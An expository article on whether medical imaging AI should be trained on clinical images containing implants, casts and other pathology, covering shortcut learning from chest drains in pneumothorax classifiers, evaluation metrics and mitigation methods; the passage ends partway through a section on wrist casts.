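# Whether medical AI should be trained on unfiltered clinical images containing implants, casts and non-degenerative pathology

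## What routine clinical images contain and why developers filter them

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an X-ray, CT or MRI scan and returns a finding, such as the probability that a bone is broken or an outline of each vertebra. Developers build most of it by machine learning, which means they collect thousands of old images for which they already know the correct finding and adjust the program until its output agrees. The images usually come from the archive where a hospital's radiology department stores its examinations. Staff made those images to treat people, so they show any metal plates, plaster casts and other illnesses the patients had. Developers disagree about whether to remove such images, alter them or train on them unchanged.

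In this debate, unfiltered clinical images are images from routine care from which developers have not removed those showing implants, casts, markers or diseases other than the target. A foreign object is anything in the picture that is not the patient's tissue, such as a screw, drain or pacemaker. "Artefact" is a broader term for any feature that does not belong to the anatomy under study, including foreign objects and the distortions that metal causes on CT and MRI.

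### What an archive returns

Children's wrists are a good first example because the compilers of one large dataset tagged nearly everything in the images. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* (Nagy, Janisch and colleagues, 2022) describes X-rays of injured wrists taken at the University Hospital Graz in Austria from 2008 to 2018. The compilers screened 20,711 X-rays and dropped only 384, all because the image was not centred on the wrist. Of the remaining 20,327, 53% came from the first visit after the injury. A cast appears in 28% and metal in 3.5%. Almost every image (99.7%) contains some text, mostly the letter L or R to mark the side. Two thirds show a fracture, 12% show signs of thinned bone, and 42 images contain a bone lesion such as a benign tumour. In *Automated AI fracture detection in initial presentation pediatric wrist X-rays*, Scherkl,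 Stranger and colleagues (2025) sorted the same collection by visit and counted 3,692 follow-up images without a cast, in addition to the 5,776 with one. Nearly half of these routine wrist X-rays therefore show treatment in progress or just finished.

Spine archives contain a mix of diseases as well as objects such as implants. *VinDr-SpineXR* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2021) started with more than 50,000 raw spine X-rays from several hospitals. The researchers removed low-quality scans and scans of other body parts, drew 5,000 examinations at random, and had radiologists put a box around every abnormality of 13 kinds. Most of the boxes marked signs of wear, including 15,562 around bony spurs and 1,155 around narrowed discs. The radiologists also boxed 536 surgical implants, 337 collapsed vertebrae, 21 foreign bodies and 12 fractures. Collapse and fracture are types of non-degenerative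 pathology, meaning disease or injury other than wear of joints and discs, as are tumours, infections and inflammatory arthritis. The researchers then trained a classifier on a single label, "abnormal", which applies to surgical screws as well as broken vertebrae.

Many mammograms contain artefacts. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, labelled 22,012 breast images by hand, trained a detector on them, and ran it over all 398,458 images in a public American collection. The detector found at least one artefact in 22% of the images. These included stickers that mark moles or lumps, breast implants, pacemakers and compression plates. In British screening data, Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, found an implant or device that caused bright areas in 0.9% of images. Those images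 came from 6.5% of the women, which is the more useful figure for planning a screening service.

### Four policies

The simplest response is exclusion, which means leaving the image out of the training data, the test data or both. Suppression keeps the patient in the data but uses software to erase the object or make it fainter. *ARNAI* (2026), a program that outlines and measures the lower spine, suppresses artefacts by replacing them with plausible image content, a step called inpainting. An obvious concern is that this content is a guess about anatomy the original image did not show.

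A developer can also keep the image as it is, which needs no extra work and suits very large collections. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) drew 911,506 head and neck studies for training from the archive of Michigan Medicine. It lists exclusions for corrupted files and types of scan, but none for implants or particular diseases. The remaining option is to keep the image and label the object. For *Convolutional Neural Networks based automated segmentation and labelling of the lumbar spine* (2020), radiologists and surgeons traced every vertebra and labelled any cages and screws in 730 training X-rays from before and after spinal fusion. Such labels give the model a separate category for metal and let researchers report results separately for patients with metalwork.

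In practice, the policies overlap. To test *ARNAI* at a second hospital, its developers reviewed 443 X-rays taken after surgery and dropped 226, for reasons such as a poor field of view or landmarks that were hard to see. The external test of a tool meant for patients with implants therefore used fewer than half of the available X-rays.

### How a classifier learns, and what can go wrong

A classifier sorts images into classes, here diseased and healthy. Training starts from a list that pairs each image with its label; Scherkl and colleagues used a table that marked every X-ray "fracture" or "no fracture". The network uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to calculate the probability *p* of disease from an image's pixels. The loss, which measures the error, is −ln(*p*) if the patient has the disease and −ln(1 − *p*) if not, so a confident wrong answer produces a much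 larger loss than a hesitant one. For every weight, the training software computes which small change would lower the loss, makes all the changes together, and moves on to the next batch of images. After many passes through the training images, the developers test the network on images that they held back.

That formula does not take into account where in the image the evidence lies. By Schueppert and colleagues' counts, about 24% of all images have a screening result other than normal, compared with 66% of images showing a triangular sticker, which radiologists place over a lump that someone has felt. A network that used only the overall rate would output 0.24 for every image. If it also responded to triangles, it could output 0.66 for images with one and 0.23 for the rest. Its average loss would then fall from about 0.555 to 0.544, even though it had used no information from the breast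 tissue. The gain is small because fewer than 3% of images carry a triangle, but nothing in the training procedure prevents the network from learning to use the triangles. On a marked image with an abnormal result, the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.41.

A triangle used like this is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not itself a sign of the disease. The sticker shows that somebody felt a lump, but the radiologist already knows that, and a model that relies on the sticker will look accurate without analysing the rest of the image. Chest drains have also been shortcuts in models for collapsed lungs, because they are used to treat the condition.

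Objects can also do harm by hiding anatomy. A breast implant absorbs much more of the X-ray beam than breast tissue does. Goldring and colleagues explain that it therefore appears very white and can obscure large parts of the image. It also limits how far the machine can compress the breast. More training data will not recover tissue that the image does not show, though taking another image from a better angle might reveal it. If that fails, the most useful output is a warning that the image is unreadable.

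A model can also fail because an image contains something absent from its training data, even when the bone is clearly visible. If developers exclude every wrist with a plate, training never adjusts the model's weights for plates, and its output for such a wrist may be sensible or absurd.

These harms call for different remedies, which explains much of the disagreement over filtering. If developers exclude images containing an object, the model can't learn to use that object as a shortcut to a diagnosis, but the object will be unfamiliar when it appears in clinical use. Keeping the images solves that problem, but the model may then learn the shortcut if the object and the diagnosis occur together in the archive. Neither policy helps much when an object hides tissue. A study that finds lower accuracy on images with implants therefore doesn't show which policy would help unless it also identifies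 which harm caused the drop.

### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration

Suppose a model reads 1,000 wrist X-rays and flags every image that it scores above some threshold. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No fracture | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 720 of 800, also 90%. Suppose that 40 of the 800 unbroken wrists are healed but still in a cast, and that the model flags 36 of them. Specificity for wrists in casts is then 10%, although overall specificity is still 90%. Researchers use the term "hidden stratification" when a good overall score conceals poor performance in an unlabelled subgroup. If the developers remove the cast images from the test set,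 specificity rises to 94% (716 of 760) without any change to the model.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the disease is. In the table, 180 of 260 flags are correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 20 fractures per 1,000 images, the model would raise 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a review of academic and commercial programs, warns that programs with robust-looking sensitivity and specificity can still produce more false alarms than a clinic can handle when they are used on images unlike their training images.

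Both measures change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 200 broken and 800 unbroken wrists make 160,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the model ranks 152,000 of them correctly. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 images that receive a score of 0.3 should turn out to show a fracture. Halving all of that model's scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same, but the predicted probabilities would be too low and a fixed threshold would miss more fractures.

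### What published studies leave out

Papers usually state their exclusion criteria in a sentence or two of the methods section. In *Fracture Detection and Localisation in Wrist and Hand Radiographs*, Bagri, Venugopal and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on more than 26,000 X-rays and avoided images with casts or hardware, reasoning that fracture detection does not typically use them. This exclusion seems not to apply to the whole system. A second model, which names the type of abnormality inside each box the detector draws, was trained on a set in which about 20% of the examples show fractures fixed with wires or screws or are other postoperative images. The paper does not reconcile this with the exclusion. More broadly, Scherkl and colleagues report that research and products for fracture detection on X-rays cover only images from the first visit.

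Spine researchers often go further and exclude diseases as well as objects. *Multi-pose-based convolutional neural network model for diagnosis of patients* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal that holds the nerves of the lower back. The researchers excluded anyone with a foreign body, even an artificial hip. *Automatic Detection and Classification of Modic Changes in MRI Images* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers signal changes in the bone next to worn discs. The researchers began with 200 patients and excluded 60 for vertebral fracture, earlier metal fixation, tumour or infection. They excluded 12 of 40 on the same grounds from their external test set, which came from a different scanner at the same hospital.

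*The RSNA Lumbar Degenerative Imaging Spine Classification (LumbarDISC) Dataset* (Richards, Flanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared dataset that follows similar rules. The dataset covers adults scanned at outpatient clinics for degenerative disease and excludes cases with spinal hardware or active non-degenerative disease, so any team that trains on it inherits those exclusions.

When developers filter the test set as well as the training set, a good result doesn't show how the model performs on the kinds of patients they excluded. Ke, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MRI to digital medicine diagnosis*, excluded patients with earlier lumbar surgery, spinal tumours, metabolic bone disease or significant trauma, then compared their model with three spinal surgeons on 50 of the remaining patients. The model reached 98% accuracy and the surgeons between 84% and 93%. They conclude that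 clinics can use the model in practice, but they didn't compare it with the surgeons on any of the excluded groups, and many patients at a back-pain clinic have already had an operation. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) similarly removed images with metal accessories, jaw fractures or jaw surgery at all its sites, including the two in Brazil and Taiwan used only for testing.

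Some teams filter images by the severity of their artefacts. In *TotalSegmentator MRI*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Berger and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled scans from a Swiss hospital's routine work to train a program that outlines 80 anatomical structures. They kept images with minor artefacts to make the program more robust, but excluded those with metal artefacts or serious motion, which can distort an image severely. This is a sensible compromise for a program that outlines structures, since nobody can trace an organ that an artefact has blacked out. However, it leaves the program with little or no training on scans distorted by metal.

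These examples do not show how often developers filter images, and studies that used unfiltered images also exist. The review of CT fracture programs comes closest to a general finding. Most of the studies it covers had at least a moderate risk of bias, often because they included patients selectively.

### The case for filtering and the case against it

Developers filter out some routine clinical images because they don't fit the model's task or are hard to label consistently. A fracture detector in an emergency department is meant to determine whether a new injury includes a fracture. An X-ray taken through a cast usually comes from a patient whose fracture has already been diagnosed, so the task is different and the correct label is less clear. Nagy and colleagues gave fracture codes to acute and subacute fractures but not to healed ones, so someone had to decide when each fracture counted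 as healed. They also coded some fractures that they knew about but could not see clearly in the view being labelled, so a model trained on those images has to learn from labels that the image alone does not clearly support.

Infection, tumour and fresh fracture can also change the signal from vertebral bone in ways that resemble the changes Liu and colleagues wanted to grade, so including them would have required more labels and more patients. The dataset had 280 original images, and a handful of infected spines among them would have been too few for the model to learn from but enough to confuse its grading. Removing an object that nearly always accompanies a diagnosis also prevents the model from learning to use that object as a shortcut.

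Even if developers filter these images out of the training set, the model will still be given images of these patients in use. A hospital like the one in Graz would have to withhold between 28% and 32% of its wrist X-rays from the software if it applied Bagri and colleagues' rule of no casts and no hardware. It would also need a reliable way to identify those X-rays. Goldring and colleagues checked the obvious method for breast implants, the field in the image file that records them, and found it filled in for only 41% of the images with an implant or device. Some of the gap is due to pacemakers, which the field was never meant to record, but the field is also inconsistent for breast implants. Goldring and colleagues advise either removing such images from the training set or giving them a dedicated subset.

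Automatic filters make different mistakes. *RIQE* (2026) had a strong reason to exclude metal, because it needed a collection of clean CT slices as a standard for judging image quality. The developers first proposed to treat anything above 1,500 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale) as metal. Ordinary dense bone exceeds that value, and the filter would have flagged 43% of slices, so they raised the limit to 2,000. They also had to switch off a test for streaks and motion, because it flagged clean images of large patients and moved in the wrong direction on a patient with two artificial hips.

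Filtering out objects leaves other confounders in place. A confounder is something associated with both the image and the diagnosis that can make a model look accurate for the wrong reason. In the stenosis study by Park and colleagues, it was probably age. Their training patients had no screws, cages or artificial hips, but those with stenosis averaged 69 years and those without averaged 49. On held-out patients from the same hospital, the AUROC was 0.914. At another hospital, where both groups averaged 69, it fell to 0.795 and specificity fell from 83% to 40%, meaning the model wrongly flagged 60% of people without stenosis. Park and colleagues think the model had picked up signs of ageing, although they also mention that the second hospital's images were sharper. They propose training on more varied images.

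Early experiments on whether this variety helps have had mixed results. When Scherkl and colleagues added follow-up wrist images, including some with casts, to their training data, their models located fractures more accurately but were no better at detecting whether a fracture was present. Legal duties concerning training data may limit developers' choices regardless of these results.

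## Chest drains in pneumothorax detection

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The air stops the lung from expanding fully, and if it builds up under pressure, it can squeeze the heart and kill the patient. Doctors treat larger ones with a chest drain, a tube inserted between the ribs to let the air escape. On an X-ray, a pneumothorax often appears only as a thin line where the edge of the lung has come away from the ribs, while the drain appears as a bright tube that is usually much easier to see.

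Doctors insert the drain after they have diagnosed the pneumothorax, so an X-ray that shows both comes from a patient whose problem is already known. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes untreated cases as life-threatening and treated ones as usually benign. A program that raises an alarm only when the X-ray shows a drain misses the untreated patients, whom an alarm would help. It can still score well on an archive in which most patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain.

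### The 2019 audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a copy of CheXNet, a then well-known chest X-ray classifier, trained on images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health had released. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Of its pneumothorax flags, 90% were correct in the drained subgroup and 60% in the undrained one.

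The 80% may be too high. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses later annotations of the NIH test images, in which 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax images (63%) have a drain. The three AUROCs fit 63% better. If both subgroups are compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUROC is the average of the two subgroup values, weighted by subgroup size. That average is 0.91 if 80% of the pneumothorax images have a drain and 0.88 if 63% do. In both cases, treated patients carry most of the weight in the overall AUROC.

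Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with new models and a second collection, CheXpert, which holds about 224,000 chest X-rays from Stanford. Every test used 300 X-rays with pneumothorax and 300 without it, and only the mix of drained and undrained cases changed. On CheXpert images, models trained on 24,000 images had an AUROC of 0.85 when all the pneumothorax cases had drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images, the same three tests gave 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised the CheXpert scores but narrowed the gap between drained and undrained cases only from 0.10 to 0.08.

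The size of the pneumothoraces would not explain a gap like this in SIIM-ACR, a public X-ray collection in which annotators have outlined each pneumothorax. Doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see, but in this collection size would make the drained cases slightly harder to detect. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for 4,758 of the X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. A drain appeared in 74% of those and in 11% of the rest. Among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, 77% had a drain, compared with 71% of the largest quarter, perhaps because the drains had already let out most of the air.

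### A test with four groups

The most direct test is in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026), which sorted X-rays from CheXpert and SIIM-ACR into four groups to separate the effect of the drain from that of the disease.

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Aligned | Misaligned |
| No pneumothorax | Misaligned | Aligned |

In the training set, 75% of the images with a pneumothorax had a chest drain, compared with 25% of the images without a pneumothorax. The test set had 100 images, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status. Aligned images follow the training association by having both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither, and misaligned images have only one of the two. Kina and Petersen calculated one AUROC for the aligned half and another for the misaligned half.

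A DenseNet, a standard type of image network, trained on 2,307 CheXpert images had an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.23 on misaligned ones. In pairs of one patient with an undrained pneumothorax and one with a drain but no pneumothorax, the model gave the higher score to the wrong patient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It relied on the drain as a shortcut even though a quarter of the training images contradicted it. On SIIM-ACR, with 8,460 training images, the AUROC was 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.50 on misaligned ones.

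### Shortcut learning as a calibration problem

Kina and Petersen argue that this failure follows from calibration. Suppose the two classes in the training set are equally large. Then 75% of the drained images and 25% of the undrained ones show a pneumothorax. A model calibrated in both groups must give drained images an average score of 0.75 and undrained images an average score of 0.25. Ordinary training pushes the model towards those averages because they lower the loss.

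Two patients with identical lungs therefore receive different scores if only one has a drain. The drained patient starts with 3 to 1 odds of pneumothorax and the undrained patient with 1 to 3, a ninefold difference before any evidence from the lung. An undrained patient with a pneumothorax outranks a drained patient without one only if the evidence from the lung is more than nine times as strong. The difference can be larger in an archive that has not been rebalanced. In Li and colleagues' sample, 87% of the drained images and 23% of the undrained ones show a pneumothorax, so the odds differ by a factor of about 22.

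The proposed remedy is to recalibrate both groups as if the disease were equally common in each. Let *r* be the model's score, *a* the prevalence in the patient's own group and *b* a reference prevalence that is the same for everyone. The corrected score is

*r*′ = (*b*/*a*)*r* / [(*b*/*a*)*r* + ((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))(1 − *r*)]

With a reference of 0.5, a drained patient with a score of 0.75 has a first term of (0.5/0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5 and a second term of (0.5/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. For an undrained patient with a score of 0.25, the terms are (0.5/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5 and (0.5/0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5, and the corrected score is again 0.5. Both patients had the average score for their group, so the appearance of their lungs did not raise or lower the model's score.

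The correction can also reverse the ranking of two patients. A drained patient with a score of 0.6 falls to 0.33, while an undrained patient with a score of 0.4 rises to 0.67. With these prevalences, the formula divides the odds by three for drained patients and multiplies them by three for undrained ones. Choosing a different reference would change the corrected scores but not the order of the patients.

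Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on held-out validation images, weighting the images so that diseased and healthy cases counted equally. For the DenseNet on CheXpert, this changed the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on aligned cases and from 0.23 to 0.73 on misaligned cases. They didn't retrain the network, so the information needed to reach 0.73 must already have been in its output. They conclude that the shortcut mainly damages the final classification step and leaves the features the network extracts largely intact.

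That conclusion is persuasive for this model, but the remedy does less than the jump from 0.23 to 0.73 might suggest. The formula never changes the order of two patients within the same group, and the fitted curves normally don't either, so the AUROC among undrained patients alone stays the same. Both reported AUROCs compare drained patients with undrained ones, so they do not measure how well the model separates sick from healthy people without drains, which is the task in an emergency department. A hospital that applies one threshold to everyone would still benefit, because undrained patients' scores rise and the model misses fewer of their pneumothoraces, but it would also get more false alarms in that group.

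The corrected score is also no longer the patient's actual probability of having a pneumothorax. Patients with a drain are more likely to have one, so the best estimate would take the drain into account. The correction makes sense if the doctor wants to know how the lung itself looks, since the doctor can see the drain without the model's help.

### How much weight the result can bear

Each half of the test has 25 diseased and 25 healthy images, so an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% range of roughly 0.59 to 0.87 by a standard approximation. Kina and Petersen's reported spread comes from ten repeated runs and doesn't account for the small number of patients. A rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be due to sampling chance, but the test is too small to reliably distinguish a method at 0.73 from one at 0.70.

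The CheXpert drain labels are a detector's predictions. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students with no experience of medical images label a few hundred X-rays. Kina and Petersen trained the detector on those labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They then discarded every X-ray with an uncertain prediction, which reduces labelling errors but probably also removes faint or partly hidden drains. The remaining images may therefore make the shortcut unusually easy to learn.

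The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, because each group has its own correction. If a patient with a drain scores 0.6 but is recorded as not having one, the correction raises the score to 0.82 instead of lowering it to 0.33. Hospital records or a drain detector might provide this information, but someone would have to measure how often either is wrong.

### Frozen foundation models

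Since 2019, many developers have adapted a foundation model, a large model trained on many images for general use, instead of training a whole network for each disease. They often freeze the model, leaving its weights unchanged and training only a small classifier on its output. Broader training might be expected to weaken the drain shortcut, and Kina and Petersen tested two frozen models on the same CheXpert images.

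| Model | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, fully trained | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The frozen models relied on the drain less than the DenseNet did, but the gap was still large. After recalibration, they did better on misaligned cases than on aligned ones, so they seem to have been overcorrected. Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty that pulls together the average scores of patients with and without drains who have the same diagnosis. On MedImageInsight, this gave 0.77 and 0.89, the best balance in the study. Recalibrating that model afterwards made it slightly worse, which they could not explain.

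Models that learn from pairs of images and radiology reports have a similar weakness. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them without further training, by comparing each X-ray with a short phrase for the disease and another for a normal chest. Five did better when the pneumothorax patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 in area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted for how common the disease is. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little ability to detect pneumothorax that a drain could improve. All six models were also poorly calibrated.

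Pedersen and colleagues examined where in its image network one of the six, MedCLIP, forms its prediction. They froze the network and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, one after each of 16 successive blocks and one at the end. Each probe predicts pneumothorax from what the network has computed up to that point. The team measured confidence as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. Confidence stayed low in every group through the first 13 blocks. It then climbed to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among the images without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain.

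In an earlier experiment, other researchers added artificial shortcuts to images and found that small, localised ones affected the later layers, while noise spread across the image affected the early ones. Pedersen and colleagues consider the late rise in MedCLIP consistent with a drain shortcut. This is weak evidence, because a network probably also needs its later layers to recognise a pneumothorax, and the largest difference they found was between diseased and healthy images.

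Their AUROCs were 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. The method of comparison may partly explain the smaller gap. If they compared drained patients only with other drained patients, as their table of subgroups suggests, a drain could not help the model tell the two classes apart, and even a model that depended on drains would show little difference. The labels are also a problem, because human annotators had marked drains only on the pneumothorax images, and a detector trained by Sourget and colleagues labelled the rest. It marked drains in 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax, which is suspiciously high compared with 11% in SIIM-ACR. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five images and found that the detector had missed a drain in three of them.

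Another way to investigate a shortcut is to check which part of the image the model relies on. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built on a frozen image network and tested on X-rays from Stanford in which radiologists had outlined the disease. For pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.973, but the most important point on the model's attention map fell inside the outline only 10% of the time. The test included few pneumothoraces, and the confidence interval for that figure runs from 0 to 30%. In a separate study with radiologists, 61% of the attention maps for pneumothorax were correct, the lowest share among 19 findings.

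Drexel and colleagues think the model probably recognised pneumothorax from context, such as a chest drain or a difference between the two lungs, because the thin line that defines the disease nearly disappears when the image is 518 pixels across. If they are right, some models use the drain because the developers shrank the images until the line was lost, and relabelling or reweighting the training data would not restore it.

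Li and colleagues also found that models were better at detecting pneumothorax than at locating it. Across eight frozen foundation models, the AUROC for detecting pneumothorax ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. When they used the same models to outline the pneumothorax, the overlap with the correct outline was 0.22 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for the heart. They attribute part of the gap to chest tubes, which can help a model classify an image but not trace the air.

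### Remedies during training

The easiest remedy to apply is group reweighting, in which mistakes on images from rare groups count for more in the loss. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SpurCon* on CheXpert, using a frozen BiomedCLIP model. About 98% of the training images in each class followed the association and 2% broke it, so each rare image counted roughly 49 times as much as a common one. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four groups the model handles worst, from 35.6% with ordinary training to 71.0%. Average accuracy on the balanced test set also rose, from 63.9% to 80.0%.

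Nadir and colleagues' own method, SpurCon, adds a step that makes the model represent two images more similarly if they come from the same patient with the same diagnosis and differ only in the device. This raised worst-group accuracy by a further two points, to 73.0%. Three older methods scored between 51% and 59%, but the researchers built them on networks originally trained on general images instead of medical ones, so the comparison probably favours SpurCon. The device label covers any support device, including pacemakers, and the researchers predicted it from a small number of labelled examples.

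Reweighting can't work if the training set has no images that show a pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without a pneumothorax. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a frozen network using 576 X-rays that showed both and 576 that showed neither. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. They then used a separate set of 600 images to estimate which direction in the network's internal features corresponds to a drain, and penalised the classifier whenever its output depended on that direction. This closed most of the gap to a classifier trained on balanced groups.

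In another version, a language model with no access to drain labels picked out tubes, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders as features that seemed unrelated to the disease. In several cases, penalising reliance on these features worked as well as balanced training or better. But balanced training itself reached only 56.0% for patients in the worst group, barely better than chance. Even when these methods stop a classifier from using the drain, they can't supply evidence that the frozen network never extracted.

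Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, trained a whole model on the NIH images after a clinician had pointed out the drain problem. An AI coding agent wrote the software, which balanced the four groups and added adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to detect the drain from the model's internal features and the model is trained to make that detection fail. The researchers measured dependence on the shortcut by the partial correlation between pneumothorax and drain, which fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false positives on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, when about 16% would be expected if drains had no influence.

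The most useful result is that the AUROC for patients without drains rose in every collection tested. It went from 0.82 to 0.86 on SIIM-ACR, from 0.87 to 0.96 on a public collection called VinDr-CXR, and from 0.70 to 0.90 at a hospital in Nagoya. Recalibration can't provide this improvement. The drain labels were again predictions, from a detector that was 97% accurate on held-out images. It was trained on the set of human annotations that covers only pneumothorax images, so its accuracy on healthy patients is uncertain.

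At its default threshold, the finished model still had a sensitivity of only 68% for patients without a drain and 55% for patients with one. The accompanying guidance says that the threshold favours specificity because a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity. It also warns that nobody has validated the model for patients who already have a drain.

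A more expensive approach is to mark the disease itself. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared two models trained on the same 34,501 chest X-rays, one using boxes that radiologists drew around the abnormalities and the other using yes-or-no labels. The model trained with boxes scored 0.87 out of 1 for locating pneumothorax, and the model trained with labels scored 0.13. On NIH images, they scored 0.55 and 0.04.

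Better localisation came with only slightly better diagnosis. The AUROC for pneumothorax rose from 0.84 to 0.87 on one external collection and from 0.83 to 0.85 on another, and the second difference was not statistically significant. The two models also differed in design and image size, so the boxes may not account for all of the improvement. Luo and colleagues did not report results for drained and undrained patients separately. Two radiologists had to annotate every image, with a third to settle disagreements. The researchers also tried adding about 180,000 CheXpert images with automatic labels to the training set of the yes-or-no model, but this did not improve its external results for pneumothorax.

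Developers can also build some of this information into the program. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, described software that finds the lungs, then classifies the small patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax, and separately identifies chest tubes. They reported comparable performance on images with and without tubes, and used the system to find pneumothoraces that had been missed in practice.

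These studies used different images and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the remedies. Reweighting is the sensible place to start because it needs only a drain label for each training image, and in Nadir and colleagues' experiment it produced nearly all of the gain. Boxes are worth adding mainly if the product has to show doctors where the pneumothorax is.

### Whether to exclude drained patients

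Excluding patients with chest drains would remove the shortcut, and it suits this task better than many others because a triage tool is meant for patients who don't have a drain yet. Developers would have to exclude all patients with drains, whether or not they have a pneumothorax. If they removed only the treated pneumothoraces, every remaining drain would belong to a patient without the disease, and the model could learn to associate drains with the absence of pneumothorax.

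The main drawback of exclusion is the loss of positive examples. It would leave 626 of the 2,379 pneumothorax images in Li and colleagues' sample, or about a quarter. In experiments by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, AUROC on undrained cases was 0.76 with 16,000 training images and 0.70 with 4,000. This gives only a rough idea of what exclusion might do, because their smaller training sets still mixed drained and undrained patients, and a model probably learns more about the lung from an undrained example than from a drained one.

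Exclusion would also discard the 266 patients in that sample who had a drain but no pneumothorax. They give the model training examples of drains without the disease, and a test set needs such patients to expose the shortcut.

Patients with chest drains still need their X-rays read to check whether the lung has re-expanded and whether the tube is in the right place. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) includes instructions for extracting this information from radiology reports. Under these instructions, a chest tube counts as incorrectly placed if the report mentions a pneumothorax on the same side that is at least moderate in size or has grown. A persistent pneumothorax beside a drain can therefore mean that the treatment is failing. Developers would have no particular reason to expect a model trained without images of drains to handle such a patient well, though it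 might.

Removing patients with chest drains from the test set lowers the score, from 0.81 to 0.77 in Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' CheXpert test, and gives a more realistic estimate of performance on new patients. By contrast, removing images of wrists in casts improved the apparent specificity in the earlier example. Reporting results separately for patients with and without drains gives the same estimate and keeps the information about treated patients.

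None of the experiments described here trained models with and without drained patients and compared them on undrained patients, so the case against exclusion is indirect. For most developers, it is still strong enough to justify keeping the images, weighting the four groups and labelling the drains in the test set by hand. A team with several thousand undrained pneumothoraces and a reliable way to keep treated patients away from the software could reasonably exclude drained patients from training.

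## Casts in children's wrist X-rays

A child with a broken wrist usually has several X-rays. The first shows the new injury. Doctors then put the arm in a cast of plaster, resin or fibreglass and take more images over the following weeks to check that the bone is healing in the right position. Removing the cast for each image is impractical (Norris, Carrion et al., *Enhancing Radiographic Diagnosis*, 2024), so it appears in these later X-rays.

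Each point in an X-ray image records how much of the beam got through everything in its path, so the cast's shadow overlaps the bone's. Plaster and bone can be hard to tell apart because their densities are similar. Plaster also varies in thickness within a cast, and an edge or fold can hide a fracture line or look like one.

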